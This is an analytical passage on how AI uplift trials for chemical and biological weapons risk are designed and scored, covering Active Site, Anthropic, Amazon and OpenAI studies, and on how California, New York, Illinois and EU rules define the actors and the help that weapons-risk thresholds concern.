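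Human uplift trials were not routine at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had both published trials in 2024, but the comparison omits them, apparently because it covered only the companies' newer models.

The Scale AI and SecureBio study also took place on a computer. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that both groups took. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

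Active Site tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. It gave participants five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus, and each came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For the other half, the researchers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results.

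The main measure was how many people finished all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. The difference favored the model group on the easiest task, keeping cells alive, which 68.8 percent completed with models and 55.3 percent without, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The table compares how much models helped people whom researchers called novices in three of the studies.

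| Task | With models | Without models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology tasks | | | 4.16 |
| Written plan, with Claude Opus 4 | 63% average score | 25% average score | 2.53 |
| Keeping cells alive in a laboratory | 68.8% succeeded | 55.3% succeeded | 1.25 |
| All three central laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded | 6.6% succeeded | 0.79 |

These ratios measure different things, since a score on a plan is not a success rate, and the studies used different people and models. The last ratio is also very uncertain because so few people finished, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. But the pattern is probably not due to chance. Participants can copy a model's answer on a written test, but they can't do that at a laboratory bench. Scale AI and SecureBio found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so some participants would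 have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

The laboratory participants also had trouble telling good advice from bad. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without them, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Those who used models more did not do better at keeping cells alive. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

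Even so, the trial found some signs that models helped novices. Active Site divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models. That group also succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner than the group without. When the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these people, models and amount of time.

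The trial's designers had planned for 18.8 percent of people to finish without models and 40.4 percent with them, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The real figures were so much lower that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Earlier laboratory trials were weaker still, with ten participants or fewer. In one of them, according to the Amazon study, Anthropic tested eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

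Studies of planning on paper do not always find a large effect either. The Amazon study found no material uplift for biological weapons, although its task resembled Anthropic's. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan, while Anthropic's had up to two days, and Amazon's also had to cover using the weapon as well as acquiring it. The model was probably weaker too. The Amazon paper does not name it, but Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same study in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* and identify the model as Nova 2.0 Lite. They report that it scored slightly below its predecessor, Nova Premier, on a difficult virology test.

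These differences matter because the thresholds concern physical acts such as creating a weapon. A planning trial covers the part where models help most, so it can exaggerate how close a novice is to succeeding. Active Site's trial covered some of the rest, but it left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It also used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what the same people would achieve with a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

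### Participants with PhDs

Trials of the upper thresholds need participants with more skill, who are scarce. To test whether Claude Mythos 5 could help develop a novel chemical agent, Anthropic recruited ten chemists with PhDs. Each worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic describes the overall uplift as moderate and reports that the chemists thought the model had substituted for expertise they lacked. Their plans looked plausible but depended on physical steps that nobody had tested.

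With only three people in the comparison group, one person scoring 30 points higher would have raised the group's average by ten points, which could be enough to turn moderate uplift into almost none. Anthropic's trial with five three-person biology teams is even harder to interpret, because the company describes no teams without the model. The "moderate-to-high" uplift in that trial is the teams' own estimate of how much the model helped them.

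Anthropic calls the participants in both trials "non-expert", even though every chemist and at least one member of each biology team had a PhD. In the Amazon study, people close to finishing a relevant PhD qualified as technical experts and graded other people's plans. The same chemist could therefore have counted as an expert in one study and a non-expert in the other. Both uses make sense in context, since Anthropic was comparing its participants with weapons specialists, but a reader who saw only "uplift to non-experts" might assume the participants were students.

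In Anthropic's trials, PhD-level experts use a model to help them write protocols for reconstructing a virus. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with that model. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, higher than the 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful on this task, but if different people used each model, some of the change could reflect who took part.

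No published trial appears to have measured how much a model helps experts in a laboratory. This is a serious gap because experts might benefit more than novices from the same model. A lack of practical skills held back Active Site's novices, but experts already have those skills and are better able to recognize bad advice. For now, the evidence on OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's upper threshold comes almost entirely from written work and from tests of models alone.

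### Days against months, and volunteers against attackers

The actor in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had up to a year. Active Site's participants had 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which was the most time anyone had in these studies. RAND's teams had 80 hours per person, and OpenAI's participants usually finished all five tasks in about three hours.

More time could raise or lower measured uplift. Novices with a model might get past the early steps and then learn the practical skills they lacked, but people without a model would also be learning and might catch up. In Active Site's trial, models mainly helped people progress sooner, which matters less to someone who has a year than to someone who has eight weeks.

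Volunteers also differ from attackers in motivation. OpenAI's participants had to pass a criminal background check and be US citizens or permanent residents. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not let them study the subject at home. A determined attacker would also work in the evenings and would not quit because the work became tedious.

Active Site's results are consistent with models being more useful to people who keep trying. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who stayed, 79.7 percent of those with models kept their cells alive, compared with 62.5 percent of those without. This 17-point gap is statistically significant and larger than the 13.5-point gap among all participants. Comparing only those who stayed is less reliable than comparing everyone, because the people who stayed in one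 group may differ from those who stayed in the other.

The Amazon researchers tried to give participants a motive. Each participant received a profile, about a page long, describing an invented attacker's life, grievances and path to extremism, and wrote the plan in the first person as that attacker. The profile may help participants think about secrecy and targets, which a student would otherwise ignore, but it cannot make them as committed as a real attacker or as afraid of arrest.

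Some features of these studies make the task easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site's novices had an equipped laboratory, materials and a service that checked their results within a day. A real novice would have to find and pay for all of this without attracting attention. Other features make the task harder. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and its participants could read online forums but not ask questions there. Participants also had to work alone, although Anthropic's wording includes groups.

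Giving participants several companies' models creates a different mismatch, because each company's threshold applies to its own model. The design is realistic, since an attacker could use all of the models, and it measures how much today's AI helps a novice overall. But if Active Site had found a large effect, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could each have argued that the other two companies' models were responsible.

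### What result counts as crossing

A developer must decide before a trial what result would be too high. OpenAI had no such limit in 2024. It treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as concerning and counted how many participants reached it, but said it was unclear how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

Anthropic set limits for its Claude 4 trial. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The second limit turned out to be impossible to reach, because the comparison group averaged 25 percent and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk. If this meant the difference between the two average scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it meant a score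 of 80 percent, people with Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

The lower limit depended just as much on the comparison group. If those 8 to 10 people had averaged 20 percent instead of 25, the uplift from Opus 4 would have been about 3.2 times, above the limit. At 30 percent, it would have been 2.1. The measured figure of 2.53 was below the limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

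The Amazon researchers used a much more elaborate rule. Some participants had the model from the start, while some who had planned without it could revise their plans with it half-way through the study. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant in both cases and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. The two effects sometimes differed, and for at least one type of weapon they went in opposite directions. A real attacker would normally have the model from the start, so a model that greatly helped people write plans but not revise them could be dangerous without meeting the rule.

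The table applies the Amazon and Anthropic rules to the same results to show how much the choice between them matters. It leaves out Amazon's requirements about statistical significance and revised plans.

| Result | Improvement | At least a tenth of the scale? | Above 2.8 times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans with Claude Opus 4 | 38 points | Yes | No |
| Written plans with Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 points | Yes | No |
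| Keeping cells alive in Active Site's trial | 13.5 points | Yes | No |

A strict rule also makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect. The Amazon researchers adjusted their statistics to avoid false alarms, as scientists normally do. OpenAI argued in 2024 that this is the wrong priority for dangerous capabilities, because overlooking a dangerous model could do far more harm than restricting a safe one. It used similar adjustments but warned readers not to rely on them alone.

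The Amazon researchers based their standard for reliability on how often past plots led to the use of a weapon, so it also varies by weapon. The average plan needed a 55 percent chance of success for chemical weapons, 26 percent for biological weapons and 7 percent for radiological weapons. The standard is therefore easiest to meet for the weapons that attackers have most often failed to use. Graders gave the radiological plans a 23 percent chance, well above the radiological standard but below the other two. The radiological result does not depend only on the low standard, since the plans also improved significantly with the model.

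Krishna and colleagues found that Nova 2.0 Lite provided uplift for radiological weapons by their own rule, but they concluded that it remained below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold. Amazon's framework refers to helping a non-expert make "a CBRN weapon", which most readers would take to mean any one of the four kinds. Amazon responded by adding safeguards, and the researchers report that the model no longer exceeded their limits when they retested it. But the case shows that a company can define its participants precisely, recruit hundreds of them, and apply a rule it wrote in advance, yet still have to interpret its threshold after seeing the results.

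## Actor wording in laws and codes of practice

Amazon could settle what "a CBRN weapon" meant because it wrote the threshold. Governments have also described the kinds of AI assistance that worry them, but regulators or courts may have to interpret those descriptions.

Early official texts named a type of person. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the danger of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want CBRN weapons, as quoted by the think tank CNAS (2023). A British government report, quoted in a U.S. Senate (2024) letter, predicted that AI would keep lowering barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors". In May 2024, ministers at an AI summit in Seoul were concerned about help to "non-state actors", a term that also covers experts, such as a terrorist with a doctorate in virology.

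The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk." One such risk is that a model will provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, but the law does not specify who receives the assistance. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

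New York and Illinois use the same definition. The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a different term for the harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is closer to California's but does not describe an attacker either. Illinois followed with SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

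| Text | Status | Actor or help it describes |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | "non-experts" |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | Not binding | "non-state actors" |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Voluntary | "malicious actors" |
| California, SB 53 (September 2025) | In force | "expert-level assistance" to anyone |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | In force from January 2027 | Same as California |
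| Illinois, SB 315 (July 2026) | In force from January 2027 | Same as California |

### Defining the help and the harm

In the state laws, "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, so the expert is a standard for the model to match. None of the three laws defines the term, so the expert could be a university lecturer, a working virologist or a weapons specialist, and few models would match all three.

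The laws make an exception for only one user, the US government, by excluding risks from its lawful activity. They treat a foreign weapons program, an extremist group and a lone graduate the same.

The laws are much more exact about harm. Their figure of 50 people is far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so they cover weaker weapons than its Preparedness Framework does. But all of the harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped someone carry out five chemical attacks that each seriously injured 45 people, the total would be 225, but no single attack would reach the threshold. The definition could miss the series of smaller chemical attacks that Anthropic expects.

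The laws also set a baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Textbooks and websites therefore count as public sources, but a rival's chatbot does not. If someone posted instructions written by a chatbot on a website, a company could argue that later models add no catastrophic risk by repeating them. But the exclusion covers only information, so it might not apply to a model that worked out why a particular experiment was failing.

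For cyberattacks, the laws cover only models that act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a gang guided a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, this part of the definition would not cover the attack, however much the model helped, but a cyber threshold based on uplift to criminals would.

### The European Union's malicious actors

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. As Georgetown's CSET explains, the code is voluntary. Companies that sign it must assess CBRN risks for every model it covers. These risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack.

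"Malicious" describes the actor's intentions but not their skill, resources or numbers. "Barriers to entry" suggests people who cannot yet make a weapon, while greater impact is also relevant to people who already can. The two parts of the definition therefore roughly match the lower and upper tiers in developers' frameworks, but the Code does not set a boundary between them.

Companies still have to consider particular attackers. The Code lists the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of risk. When testing a model, a company must also draw out at least as much of its capability as the relevant "misuse actors" could. To do this, testers must decide how skilled those actors are and what tools they have. The Code's glossary defines neither "malicious actors" nor "misuse actors".

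The Code's glossary defines people who might steal a model. Its "non-state external threats" almost exactly match the outside attackers in RAND's OC3 category, except that the budget limit is €1 million instead of $1 million. Like Google, the Code describes potential thieves in detail but is vague about who might use a model to make weapons.

### One model under three definitions

Suppose a model can diagnose a failing virus culture as well as a senior virologist. A novice cannot use its answers, because they require mastery of dozens of laboratory techniques. A virologist who wants to make a known pathogen can use them, and an attack with that pathogen could kill several hundred people.

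Under SB 53, whether a model provides expert-level assistance does not depend on who can use it. The law names no actor, but the developer must still estimate how many experts would attack to decide whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". In the earlier invented example, all experts together make one attempt a century, so a model that raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points would add an average of one successful attack every 500 years. One developer might call that risk immaterial, while another might consider it material because so many people could die.

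The EU Code requires the company to assess the risk whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. If the virologist could not have rescued the culture alone, the model has lowered a barrier for a malicious actor. The company must then decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, and can proceed only if it is.

The model does not cross OpenAI's novice threshold, because it does not enable a novice to do anything. For the same reason, it probably belongs in the lowest CBRN tier of the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators, even though it answers like an expert.

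The table compares this case with two others.

| What the model does | SB 53 | EU Code | OpenAI's novice threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help that only an expert can use | Covered if the risk is foreseeable and material | Covered | Not crossed |
| Enables a novice through patient but elementary coaching | Unclear | Covered | Crossed |
| Enables a novice to make an agent that could harm at most 45 people at once | Not covered, unless property damage could exceed $1 billion | Probably covered | Crossed, read literally |

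The coaching case is unclear under SB 53 because elementary explanations are not expert-level in the ordinary sense. A regulator could reasonably argue that any help enabling a novice to make such a weapon is expert-level if judged by its results, but that reading would make the threshold depend on what the user achieves, which the wording does not mention.

The choice of definition also affects a company's employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had good reason to think the virologist's model posed such a danger could be protected even though the model had not crossed OpenAI's novice threshold. If an attack followed, SB 53 would require the company to report it whether the attacker was a novice or an expert.

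### How OpenAI combines the wordings

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document combines wording from three sources.

| Part of OpenAI's document | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53 |
| Description of CBRN risk | Lower barriers for "malicious actors" | EU Code |
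| Middle CBRN tier | "novice actors", compared with the tools of 2021 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

OpenAI omitted serious injuries from the severity figure it borrowed from California's SB 53, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. This may make no legal difference, because OpenAI also says that the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But an employee who relied on OpenAI's shorter description could overlook such an attack.

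The three wordings also do not fit together well. OpenAI's description of CBRN risk includes significantly lower barriers for malicious actors, which would include a hostile virologist. Yet OpenAI places a model that lowers barriers for experts in the lowest tier. It could resolve this by saying that the lowest tier covers only small reductions in barriers for experts. The word "minor" currently applies to uplift but not clearly to barriers.

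### Whether the definitions bind the companies

SB 53 does not require a company to define the actors in its thresholds in any particular way. But a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI put its definition of a novice in its SB 53 framework, so California can hold the company to it. The same definition was originally a voluntary commitment in the Preparedness Framework.

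The obligation is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that deciding whether a model has reached one is a "holistic judgment". It does not list the safeguards that each CBRN tier requires, so even if the attorney general proved that OpenAI had put a model in the wrong tier, the state might struggle to show which promised safeguard was missing.

OpenAI can also change the definition. Under SB 53, a company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. The justification does not have to show that the new wording is as strict as the old. If OpenAI replaced "novice" with "expert", it would have to explain the change publicly, which it did not do when it removed the 2023 example of a biology course. But the attorney general could not reject the new wording just because it was weaker.

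Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance framework counts under the law, the policy's reference to people with undergraduate STEM degrees is legally binding only if the compliance framework repeats or adopts it. A company could therefore describe attackers precisely in a voluntary policy but loosely in the document a state can enforce.

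A regulator might challenge that separation. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could fit the voluntary policies too. The companies could reply that the law refers to the framework they publish to comply with it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If Anthropic announced that a model did not significantly help science graduates despite having clear evidence that it did, the separate compliance framework would not protect the company.

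### Enforcing a threshold with a vague actor

Suppose a laboratory trial found that an OpenAI model enabled many biology graduates to make a harmless stand-in for a known agent, but did not help people who had taken only one biology course. Suppose OpenAI then kept the model in its lowest CBRN tier. The attorney general could argue that the graduates had "a basic relevant technical background" and that the model had therefore reached the middle tier.

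OpenAI could reply that a biology degree is more than basic and that "anyone" requires the model to enable less educated people too. Its 2023 example of an introductory course would support this reply, but its 2024 experiment, which set no upper limit on the students' training, would help the attorney general. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

A threshold can be enforceable even if it defines the actor vaguely. Courts often interpret vague terms, and some results would be hard to dispute. If most people with a single biology course succeeded with the model and none succeeded without it, OpenAI could not easily claim that no novice had been enabled. A vague definition mainly protects a company in borderline cases, where the threshold is supposed to give an early warning.

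Procedural promises are much easier to enforce because an investigator can check them without deciding who counts as a novice. OpenAI, for example, says it will assess its framework at least once every 12 months and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. But the maximum penalty may not deter a company from breaking such promises. California's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

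The EU Code requires risk tiers to be "measurable", which provides another way to challenge a vague definition. A tier would arguably fail this requirement if two competent testers agreed on what a model had done for every participant but disagreed about whether the participants were novices. OpenAI says its CBRN tiers include a system that "quantifies model capabilities", but the tiers contain no success rate or share of novices. The company could answer that its test scores make the tiers measurable. The EU's AI Office receives companies' complete frameworks, so it may see more of that evidence than the public does.

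The Code also requires each set of tiers to include one that the model has not reached. The top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's May 2026 document closely matches the Critical threshold that Astra crossed in September. If Astra also reached that tier, OpenAI needs to add a higher one to comply with the Code. A regulator can check compliance with this rule much more easily than whether an unspecified novice could make a weapon.

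Illinois will require independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it was the first state to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, auditors will check every year from 2028 whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. They will have access to unredacted documents, so they could see an actor definition withheld from the public. If the definition is vague even in those documents, the auditors will have to interpret it or accept the company's interpretation.

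### Why lawmakers leave the definition to developers

Lawmakers have good reasons not to define a novice themselves. Evidence about who benefits from a model is still limited, and a legislature that defined novices as science graduates in 2025 might have learned by 2027 that laboratory technicians mattered more. A state may also need a year or more to amend a law, while developers can revise a framework in weeks.

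California law requires a state department to recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Definitions based on computing power and revenue meet that test much better than one based on "novice" would. However, the yearly review does not have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the undefined phrase "expert-level assistance" in that definition could remain unchanged while models improve.

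The main drawback of letting developers set their own thresholds is that their results are hard to compare. In SB 53, the legislature said the public needed "standardized, and objective reporting". But two companies can comply with the law while defining "novice" differently, and then their published results mean different things.

Lawmakers could require companies to describe the actor behind a capability threshold without choosing that actor for them. Draft guidance on misuse risk from NIST, the US standards agency, already encourages developers to identify threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how. A useful profile for a weapons threshold would include the attacker's education, laboratory practice, budget, team size and existing tools. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, so a finished NIST standard could influence their frameworks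 without a new law. However, a company might explain that it had decided not to follow part of the standard.

New York is better placed than California to make companies describe the attacker they assume. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" defining its thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this. A company that wrote only "low-skilled actor" would have more trouble meeting New York's requirement. New York's new AI office can also make rules to implement the law and consider further publication requirements. It could let each company choose which attacker to assume, require it to publish a short profile of that attacker, and penalize it for failing to do so.
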